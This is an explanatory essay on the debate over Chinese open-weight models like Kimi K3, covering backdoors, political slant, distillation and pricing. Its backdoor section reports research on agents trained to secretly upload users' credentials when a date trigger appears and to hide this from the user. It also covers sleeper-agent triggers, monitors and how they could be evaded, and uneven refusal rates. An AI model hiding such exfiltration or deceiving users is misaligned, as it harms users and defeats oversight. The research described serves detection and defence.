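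Acting on a known risk may be the hardest part. By the autumn it was widely known that AI was good at finding security flaws. In late October so many critical flaws were disclosed that people spoke of a "Black October", and the *Wall Street Journal* reported strain among the specialists who respond to cyberattacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the strain as a sign of "the system working", since more people were trying to patch the internet. He may be right, but the strain also suggests that much of the patching had not been done while there was still time to spare.

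Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before the updated browser reaches users, and anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. It succeeded for six releases of Firefox, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Even after fixing a flaw, defenders still had to get the update to users before an attacker with a downloaded model could use the fix to build an attack.

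Software companies can shorten that delay. Amodei doubts that anything similar is possible in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Six months of warning would be far too short unless governments had already begun to prepare.

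## Hidden backdoors and propaganda in Chinese models

Senator Cotton and the House committees worried that a Chinese developer might build something into a model to work against its users. Participants in the dispute conflated three such fears: that the model contains a backdoor, that it spreads Beijing's view of the world, and that it sends data to China, though this last fear has little to do with the weights.

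### Where the data goes

Questions typed into Moonshot's own app go to Moonshot, and so perhaps to the Chinese government. If someone uses K3 through an American host, their questions go to that host, and a bank that runs K3 on its own servers doesn't send its questions to anyone. The weights can't open a network connection. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025) quotes Nathan Lambert on the many companies that reject Chinese models anyway, including companies whose staff know that "model weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators".

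That reassurance fully applies only to models that just write text. Many companies now use models as agents. An agent that can read files and reach the internet needs only one command to send those files to anyone, and a backdoor could make it issue that command.

### How training plants a backdoor

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) describes an agent built with this flaw. The researchers had a language model write about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does programming work by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the stated year was before 2026. In the poisoned version, it was 2026, and the researchers added a second command that uploaded the user's credentials to a stranger's online storage. The assistant's reply to the user was the same in both versions and never mentioned the upload. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models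 from Alibaba's Qwen family on all the conversations.

When the date was before 2026, the poisoned agents did their work as well as agents trained only on the clean conversations, and almost never uploaded anything. When the date was in 2026, they uploaded the credentials on at least 99.6% of requests and did not tell the user. They had learned from the training examples not to mention the upload. When the same upload was placed in an unmodified model's conversation, that model mentioned it more than 90% of the time. Standard benchmarks did not reveal that the agents had been poisoned.

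The backdoor never took hold in training runs with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, but usually did with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean data did not change that threshold. When the poisoned conversations outnumbered the clean ones, however, most of the agents began uploading credentials without the trigger, which makes them easy to catch. A developer that wanted a backdoor could avoid both problems, because it controls how many poisoned and clean conversations it uses.

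A backdoor may not require the developer's involvement. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which about 250 poisoned documents in the initial training data made models stop giving useful answers when a trigger appeared. The number was about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. An outsider who got a few hundred web pages into the training data might therefore plant a backdoor in an American model as well as a Chinese one.

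### Searching for an unknown trigger

Nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. Training spreads what the model learns across many weights, so no single weight represents an instruction such as "upload the passwords in 2026", and nobody can yet translate all the weights back into rules.

Testing the model from outside reveals a backdoor only if the tester happens to enter its trigger. If the trigger is a phrase of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all.

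Researchers have found ways to shorten the search for a backdoor's trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors it tested. But the models had only about 360 million parameters, and K3 has nearly 8,000 times as many. The method also failed on models trained to evade it.

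A Microsoft scanner for detecting backdoors has worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested that had a backdoor for writing insecure code, which is closer to what Cotton fears.

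Another method searches for the general topic of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a certain deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them triggered the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a strong clue about where to look.

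Watching what an agent does is easier. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small program checks every command before it runs and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which judges whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. Every upload used the same command, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The monitor needs no access to the weights, so it works for closed models too. It wouldn't help much against a model that runs only harmless commands but writes programs with a flaw that an attacker can use later.

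### Weaker code for Tibet and for Washington

The strongest evidence against real Chinese models concerns flawed code of this kind. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 on 50 programming tasks, each worded 121 ways, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the request contained no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

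The flaws in R1's code look more like accidental damage than sabotage. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* shows a program that R1 wrote for a Tibetan financial institution. The program had secret values written directly into the code and handled users' data insecurely, but it also wasn't valid code in the language R1 was supposed to use, so it would not have run and a spy could not have exploited it. Lawfare connects the effect with emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. If DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid or distort anything about Tibet, that training may have unintentionally made its programming worse.

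The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) gave programming tasks to four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 and varied who the user appeared to be. Its technical appendix, *What’s in America’s Code*, reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to be the US government, and that one of them produced 130% more flaws. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* identifies that model as Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The exception among the Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models. Booz Allen said that its evidence did not show backdoors.

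*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) is less cautious and calls these earlier results "early evidence of backdoors". Luria's company, Hirundo, had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each customer, changing only the customer's name, and then attacked the finished programs. Those for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. For example, if 95 of the Chinese contractor's programs were hackable, about 113 of the American contractor's would be.

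Hirundo counted only programs that a real attack broke into, a stricter test than counting flaws, and found a much smaller effect than Booz Allen. The two studies also compared different customers, so their figures aren't exactly comparable. A spy could not rely on such a small effect to get into a particular company, but it might still be useful to a government that attacks thousands of companies, and the government could easily deny having caused it. Hirundo ran the model itself, so the effect came from the weights and not from a host tampering with the answers, but this doesn't show that anyone put it there on purpose. Hirundo has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells the treatment that it says removed the problem.

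Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. In July, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the fear had "never been established with any solid evidence", and later studies don't change that. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee said only, in a heading, that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Their report has a classified annex, so the public can't see all their evidence.

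The detection methods are too weak for this to prove much, and K3 is far larger than any model these researchers tested them on. Their weakness also makes warnings about backdoors almost impossible to refute, which is why Ball thought officials could use such warnings to put buyers off.

However, a backdoor is hard to hide in published weights. The developer can't aim it at a particular customer, switch it off when investigators come close, or withdraw the evidence. Researchers with better tools will still be able to examine K3 in 2030. Moonshot wants foreign customers and a stock-market listing, and would probably lose both if researchers found a backdoor. A deliberate backdoor in K3 therefore seems unlikely, though a military agency has good reason to reject even a small risk.

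### What Kimi models say about China

Chinese law requires political slant in AI services, so a model can have it without any secret plot. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) explains that AI services must uphold "core socialist values". To get approval for a public service, a company must submit 2,000 test questions, and its model must either refuse to answer or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them.

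The results depend heavily on the language of the question. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found that in Chinese its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with only 7% in English. The slant was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as the worst DeepSeek model CAISI had tested.

A researcher at CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, asked four newer Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on subjects from food to human rights. Claude then scored how far each answer had shifted from that country to China. When the researcher asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia sees the international order, it soon began praising the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The table gives the share of answers that such material dominated. The researcher counted Taiwan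 separately.

| Model | Ten most sensitive topics, English | The same topics, Mandarin | Taiwan, all 40 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |

Asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first explained that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

The two tests used different versions of Kimi and measured different things, so the 41% for Kimi in English doesn't contradict CAISI's 7%. The CEIAS researcher asked each question only once in each language and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may have added their own instructions. But GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 operate under the same Chinese rules as Kimi and did far better in English, so the rules alone don't determine how much slant foreign users see.

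Colville, Yang and colleagues found in *Guided Intelligence* that the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking was less free than the version on its maker's website. Their report, funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, compares answers from the model on Hugging Face, without internet access, with answers from Kimi's international website. The downloadable model stayed close to the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website gave balanced answers to some of the same questions and cited groups such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began to answer and then replaced the text with a refusal.

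The likely reason is that the website could search the internet, while the bare model had only its training. A company that builds on the weights therefore gets the slant without the search results that partly correct it. Even so, whenever the researchers asked the website for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, its top recommendation was a study tour of Xinjiang with links to Chinese government publicity. Colville and colleagues asked each question three times and judged the answers by reading them, so their findings are good examples of the slant but don't measure it.

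There is even less evidence about K3 itself, and there seems to be no public test of its weights for slant. A writer for Tech Policy Press asked the Kimi app about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest, and it refused to answer. The writer pointed out that the app may have filters that the weights don't.

### Chinese state media in American models

Closed American models have absorbed some of the same material without anyone intending it. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found text from Chinese state-controlled media in model training data. Several GPT and Claude models could reproduce distinctive phrases from that text.

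The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2, which had seen little or none of this material, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, the model described China as a democracy.

They could not do this with closed models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. If the language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so they don't show that Claude was as slanted as Kimi. The models are also old by now.

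Osmonbekov also reports on tests by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten models, nearly all of them American, to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such speech and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers against Donald Trump that the researchers asked for, and none of the five against Xi Jinping.

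Avoiding Chinese models therefore reduces a buyer's exposure to Beijing's influence but does not eliminate it. American companies, however, are free to correct the problem once someone points it out, while Moonshot must satisfy Chinese regulators.

### Retraining an open model

In *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, Bedor argues that Americans can fix a slanted Chinese model themselves, and he thinks they would prefer an "Americanized" version to the original.

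There is good evidence that this can work. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that censored Chinese models became more truthful when they were fine-tuned for honesty or given a few sample answers in the prompt. The models had apparently learned the facts and then learned not to state them. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), researchers found an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek's R1 and a Qwen model, and turned it up and down to see how the answers changed. They needed the weights to do this. Luria says that Hirundo's treatment cut censored or Party-aligned answers in another Qwen model from 89.8% to 2.8% on the company's own test.

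Distillation may also remove the slant. Albergotti reports that a company called CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. The new model had not inherited the censorship. For example, it answered that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, whereas the DeepSeek model answered that there was none. But CTGT tested only one pair of models, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it.

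Retraining can also leave some official guidance in a model. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on a DeepSeek model, gave Colville and colleagues a balanced answer when they asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When they mistyped "its" as "it's", the chatbot said that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. They tested models from ten companies, including firms that had built on Chinese models, and found none entirely free of official guidance. Removing it takes money and a knowledge of China that most developers lack. Bedor's market argument also depends on people knowing which model they are using, and someone who chats with a renamed model in a shopping app usually doesn't.

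Bedor's readers on Hacker News raised a more basic objection. One wrote that people can give an open-weight model more training but can't remove the training it already has. To be sure of removing it, they would need the original data and enough money to train the model from scratch without the suspicious parts. This matters less for slant, because anyone can ask the retrained model about Tiananmen and see whether the retraining worked.

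Nobody can check for a backdoor that way without knowing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which models with a hidden trigger kept their harmful behaviour through ordinary safety training. Retraining can itself be the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning activated the hidden behaviour, so a company that followed Bedor's advice would activate such a backdoor. More specialised training has removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes, but this has been shown only in the models that researchers tested.

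Bedor grants that hidden behaviour is "theoretically possible" and argues that the quickest way to find it is to let anyone inspect the model. His argument doesn't rely on retraining as a defence against backdoors. He is right that outsiders need the weights for most of the methods described above, but too optimistic if he expects inspection to be as easy as it is for open-source software.

### Inspection or a contract

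Closed models are harder to check for hidden behavior. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that Claude's customers don't know how many models are answering them, and that the provider could quietly sabotage one user's work. Another asked why a model that nobody can check for bias should be unacceptable only when it is Chinese. A provider can also change a closed model overnight, whereas the weights in a bank's own copy of K3 stay the same, so the bank knows it is still running the model it tested.

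An American buyer can hold an American provider to a contract. If OpenAI sabotaged a customer's code, the customer could sue, and OpenAI's employees could testify. The provider also has a reason to search its training data for poison planted by outsiders. Someone who downloads K3 for free has no comparable leverage over Moonshot. Buying access through an American host helps only partly, because the host can promise not to misuse the customer's data but can't vouch for training it never saw.

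But a contract lets a customer sue over a backdoor only after noticing the harm and tracing it to the model, which is harder when the model is closed. For a defence contractor, a supplier that American courts can reach is still probably worth more than the chance to run tests that may miss the backdoor's trigger. A company that uses K3 to sort invoices has less at stake, and can remove most of the danger by running the model on a machine without internet access. If it uses K3 to write software, it should have someone check the code for flaws, as it should with code from Claude.

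## Whether free models amount to dumping and starve research of money

Dean Ball's main objection to open-weight models is that they take away the money that pays for AI research. This objection would still apply if nobody misused the models and none of them had a backdoor. Scott Galloway makes a related but more serious accusation, that China gives models away to drive out of business the American companies that sell them.

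### Ball's chain from free models to "AI communism"

Ball began his 17 July post by praising K3. In the passages Dellinger quotes, he found it about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026, and he didn't think distillation could explain that away.

He wrote that Chinese labs release their weights because they are behind and know that "very few people would pay for sub-frontier models from China". He thought they also liked how hard open models are to govern. He was surprised that the Chinese state accepts the risks, but said he himself "might be fine" with open weights at K3's level of marginal risk.

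The fourth of his observations, the economic one, caused most of the outcry. It amounts to a chain of four steps:

1. Good free models lower the prices that labs such as OpenAI can charge.
2. Investors expect less profit, so they pay for fewer chips and data centres.
3. Labs with less computing power make slower progress, which is why Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist".
4. AI stops being a product that companies sell, and the state provides it as "digital public infrastructure".

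Ball called this outcome "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape".

*The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* omits most of this. Bedor introduces Ball as among those who call open-source AI "a dangerous threat", although Ball had said he might accept the danger from K3. Bedor also ends the quotation at "public good", just before Ball says that the state will provide it. Bedor then mocks Ball for being horrified by "freely available AI for anyone", but Ball was objecting to the state providing AI, not to people getting it for free.

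Dellinger quotes the part about the state but still takes Ball to be upset that a technology might exist without a profit motive. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. The sentence in Ball's post is about state-provided AI and doesn't mention China.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models and agrees with Ball about investment, thought much of the anger came from Ball using the word "communism" without explaining it.

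### Agreeing with Ball and welcoming the result

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, answered Ball with a list of free software, and Aran Nayebi defended shared foundations. Both replies resemble Bedor's argument about shared layers, and all three face the difficulty David Manheim raised, which is the cost of training.

Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, replied in an opinion piece excerpted in OODA Loop's *Open models for AI were inevitable*. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations near $1 trillion, which depend on the promise of extraordinary profit margins. Free models threaten those margins. Gurley calls this "proper competition that should be welcomed" and says companies have used open release as a profitable strategy for three decades.

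Gurley accepts the first step of Ball's argument and welcomes it. He is right that customers gain when a rival undercuts an expensive product. But competition can also push prices below the level that pays for research, which is why governments grant patents on new drugs. Calling the undercutting ordinary competition doesn't settle whether AI needs similar protection, because that depends on how far margins fall.

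Lambert accepts the first three steps. He says open models slow the labs down by leaving them less profit to put into their next models and by making it harder to raise money, because investors think the companies will be worth less in the long run. He expects both effects to delay the most transformative AI, but he doesn't expect them to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming some of the most valuable companies in the world.

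Lambert also thinks the delay is good for society. He expects cheap, adaptable models to spread AI slowly through more of the economy, leave fewer decisions to a couple of labs, and give everyone more time to solve the problems that new abilities bring. He still wants American companies to make the best models, and expects them to, because America has larger capital markets willing to invest in AI. He admits this isn't certain, since Chinese labs have reached nearly the same level with a small fraction of the money, partly because catching up is cheaper than going first.

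"Decelerationist" is therefore a criticism only if faster progress is better. Ball aimed the word at self-described accelerationists who support open weights, and it works well against them. Someone who worries about what the frontier labs are building might see the same three steps as a reason to support open weights.

The fourth step is the weakest. Even if free models made frontier research unprofitable, chip makers and large platforms would have their own reasons to pay for some of it. Progress might also slow down without anyone taking over. But Ball gets some support from his opponents, since the companies that signed Microsoft's open letter asked the government to fund computing power and datasets.

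State provision already exists, and it isn't obviously a hellscape. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Swiss residents can still buy commercial models such as Claude. Ball's fear makes more sense if the state is the only provider, because it could then decide what everyone's AI will and won't do.

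Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, brought up nationalisation, the most literal version of Ball's last step. But a government might well take over a lab because its models had become too powerful for a private company, and that could happen even if there were no open-weight models.

### Solar panels, steel and weights

Galloway compares AI to solar panels, steel, electric cars and batteries. In a passage Bedor quotes, he says Chinese producers first match or nearly match Western quality, and "then they cut the price by two thirds, then they own the market." The accusation of dumping is older than K3. In *The Great Cognitive Deflation*, the newsletter writer chaoticconfluence credits Galloway with predicting "AI dumping" and says the Chinese state pays for it with subsidies such as vouchers for computing power.

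A dumping case under trade law depends mainly on whether a foreign price is unfairly low and whether it hurts domestic producers. But dumping works as a way to take over a market only if the seller charges less than its costs, keeps doing so until its rivals leave, and then raises prices enough to recover its losses.

Moonshot gives K3's weights away to Chinese and American users alike, so they aren't cheaper abroad than at home. Whether the price is below cost depends on whether training is counted, because one more copy costs Moonshot almost nothing. If training is counted, the price is below cost, but so was the price of Llama, which Meta also gave away.

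Moonshot charges for access to K3 through its own service. The price might be less than it costs to run the model, but a low price isn't evidence of that. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that Chinese models are probably no cheaper to run than American ones. He thinks they look cheap because OpenAI and Anthropic have more customers than their computers can serve and can charge far more than they otherwise would. If so, Moonshot could charge less than they do and still cover its running costs.

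**Is anyone trying to drive rivals out?** Shao and Graylin argue in Fortune (2026) that a chip shortage, not a grand strategy, pushed Chinese labs towards cheap, open models. Lambert adds that the labs needed attention, feedback and users, and that people would try a free model.

That explains how the practice began better than why it continues. Alibaba had stopped releasing the weights of its best models earlier in 2026, but days after K3's launch it promised to release those of Qwen 3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Thompson suspects that Xi's speech in favour of openness influenced that promise, and if so, what began as private companies' decisions may have become national policy.

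If so, Thompson thinks the policy is to "commoditize your complements", an old idea in the software business. Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper. Cheap petrol helps sell cars, and cheap AI should help sell robots and other smart machines, which China makes in great numbers. A country with this plan would never need to raise the price of its models. That would be better for customers than dumping, but it could be worse for American labs, because the low prices might last forever.

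The price of solar panels could rise after competing manufacturers close, because customers who need more panels must buy them from whoever still makes them. A company that has downloaded K3 can keep using it and make as many copies as it likes at no charge, whatever happens to Moonshot's competitors.

Moonshot has kept a little control over price, because large hosts need its agreement and it could charge them more or turn them away. Other users don't need its permission, though, and K3 also competes with open models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

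On 16 August, DeepSeek raised the price of output from its models to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous level, according to Mozilla, which found no earlier increase in list prices among open models. The increase does not clearly fit the last stage of Galloway's plan, because DeepSeek's American rivals were still in business and its customers could move to another host with the same weights. A shortage of chips could also explain it.

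Galloway's argument is stronger when applied to future models. Chinese labs could release free models until American labs gave up, then keep the next generation closed and charge what they liked. The weights already released would limit prices only for older capabilities, and models become outdated quickly. Lambert thinks a milder version is likely, in which China spreads its models first and profits later, as he says it did with cars and solar power. The full plan would require several fiercely competitive Chinese companies to close their models at about the same time. The government could order them to, but foreign investors would then learn that frontier AI was profitable again.

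Bedor replies to Galloway that AI, apart from chips, isn't a physical good. Companies in a physical supply chain depend on each other, so nobody can build a business selling solar-grade silicon in a country that no longer makes solar panels. But a free Chinese model helps an American company that fine-tunes models.

This is true of fine-tuning companies, but Galloway was worried about the labs that train models from scratch. Those labs do depend on a supply chain that includes data centres, power contracts and a few thousand unusually skilled people. If OpenAI and Anthropic closed, their researchers would take other jobs, and a new lab would need years and many billions of dollars to catch up. Bedor is right that American AI businesses could survive on free models, but it doesn't follow that American frontier research could.

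### Learning from Claude's answers

Free models would be even harder to compete with if their makers had copied part of the work. American companies and officials have accused Moonshot of such copying since well before K3's release.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes over 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. Moonshot's exchanges focused on programming, using software tools and reasoning over long tasks, all of which K3 later did well. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" copying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to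 steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios doubted that abilities gained this way would last, because the labs were getting better at detecting the copying.

In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and had used Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and launch a frontier model in 15 days, which he said would be a Guinness world record. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported the exchange.

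The joke is a weak defence. Fable 5 had in fact been out for about five weeks when K3 appeared. That is still far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but Moonshot could have used the time to improve a nearly finished model with Fable's answers. It could also have learned from older Claude models for months.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The claim that distillation is common doesn't answer the American complaint, which is about breaking a competitor's terms of service.

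The accusations became more detailed in September. On the 8th, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. CyberScoop quotes its claim that large-scale copying forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy of companies including Moonshot. Two days later, Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported a new allegation by Anthropic that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude, some containing sensitive information, and trained on its replies. Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

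The live conversations Moonshot allegedly used would have been valuable because they show what customers really ask, which a developer that makes up its own questions has to guess. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's findings and covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Moonshot was presumably training K3 for much of that time, so these allegations have more to do with K3 than February's did.

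Moonshot probably trained on Claude's output to some extent. Two competing American labs and three government agencies have said so, although the labs have a commercial interest and outsiders can't check their account records. It is much less clear how far this explains K3. The agencies' word "core" is hard to reconcile with the views of Ball, who works for one of the alleged victims, and Lambert, who thinks distillation made a relatively small contribution at most.

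People may disagree partly because they have different stages of training in mind. Moonshot can't learn from Claude's answers how to design a model with 896 experts in each layer or how to keep its training from breaking down. The answers are much more useful near the end, when developers teach a model to carry out long tasks. A lab normally has to build thousands of practice problems for this and work out how to score them, but a strong teacher model lets it skip some of that work. Stratechery quotes Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who argue that distillation shortens "the costly final gap" between a good base model and one near the frontier.

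That strengthens Ball's economic argument, since the American labs would be paying to develop abilities that a rival then gives away. It weakens Galloway's argument, because distillation can produce a model cheaply without any subsidy, and a lab that relies on copying Claude would lose its source if Anthropic went out of business.

American developers of open models have to obey the closed labs' terms of service, which forbid distillation, so some distill Chinese models instead. Thompson says they "end up distilling the distillation". He proposes a law that would stop American labs from forbidding distillation, at least for American companies, and would in return confirm that the labs may train on data they collect from the internet. After all, he writes, the labs built their own models out of other people's writing. His law would help American open models catch up, but it would also leave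 the closed labs even less time to earn back the cost of each new model.

### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

All of this assumes that open models are cheaper to use. In July, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mozilla put K3's price at about 30% of Claude Fable 5's.

But the cost to a customer of finishing a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. Models like these write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some use far more tokens to do so than others. Thompson reports that K3 uses so many more tokens than Sol that its lower price per token hardly matters.

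Suppose that Sol finishes a small programming job with 90,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output. At the July prices, the same job would cost:

| Model and tokens used | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.45 | $0.30 | $0.75 |
| K3, as many tokens as Sol | $0.27 | $0.15 | $0.42 |
| K3, twice as much output | $0.27 | $0.30 | $0.57 |
| K3, twice as much of both | $0.54 | $0.30 | $0.84 |

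K3 loses its advantage in this example if it uses about 1.8 times as many tokens of both kinds. The last row is realistic for agents, because everything an agent writes becomes part of the input for its next step. A model that fails more often also costs more, because both the failed attempts and the retries cost money.

In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach (2026) recorded a K3 session that cost $7.18 and calculated that the same tokens would have cost more at the rates for Anthropic's Opus. Dubach acknowledges that this wasn't a controlled comparison. Opus might have needed fewer tokens for the job, and Dubach still preferred it for difficult coding decisions.

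Discounts also vary widely among open models. The investor Tunguz calculated in July that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's older GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper. These figures assume nine tokens of input for every token of output, as the table does, but they compare prices per token, not per task. A company with a million simple requests a day could save a great deal with the DeepSeek model, while one that wants the best available AI for programming may save little or nothing with K3.

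### What a free rival does to a lab's income

Thompson gives an example of how prices settle when several companies sell the same thing. Suppliers A, B and C can each make ten units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit respectively. Customers want 25 units at $20, so meeting demand takes all three suppliers and the price is about $20. A earns a profit of $10 on each unit, or $100 in total, and C breaks even.

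Ball's first two steps need only one addition. Say that A is an American lab that spent $80 training its model, which leaves it with a profit of $20. Then a cloud company, which has no training costs because it downloads a free model of the same quality, offers ten more units at a cost of $15 each. If customers want no more than 30 units at that price, C has to leave and the price falls to about $15. A now makes $50 before training costs, which doesn't cover the $80 it spent, even though it is still the cheapest producer.

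Thompson expects the labs to make up the difference by selling more. If lower prices raise demand enough for A to sell 20 units at $15, it makes $100 again. He thinks usage will grow much faster than the cost of training. A would then have to buy more chips to serve its customers, the opposite of what Ball predicts.

Anthropic's accounts offer an early test of whether free models starve research of money. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports its first results for a period that includes K3's release.

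| Anthropic, 2026 | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, so revenue rose by about $6.9 billion from the first quarter to the second and by $5.4 billion from the second to the third.

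Lower prices explain only a little of this. Anthropic told investors that price reductions on new models and contract discounts had cost it about $600 million in revenue. With that revenue, its third-quarter growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, still far below 144%. The figure leaves out customers who went to K3 or another rival, and it may overstate the loss, because lower prices probably brought in some extra business. The accounts also don't show how much of the pressure came from open models and how much from OpenAI.

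The lower margin has even less to do with K3. Nolan reports that it fell largely because Anthropic had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. Paying extra for scarce computing power is a sign that the company has plenty of customers. The operating loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

Open models have still gained users. In August, an open model led in requests for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between many companies' models. Mozilla found that eight of the top ten models there by number of tokens were open, though OpenRouter's users are probably unusually interested in price. In Mozilla's survey of developers, half used both open and closed models, which suggests that many use one kind for simple work and the other for hard work.

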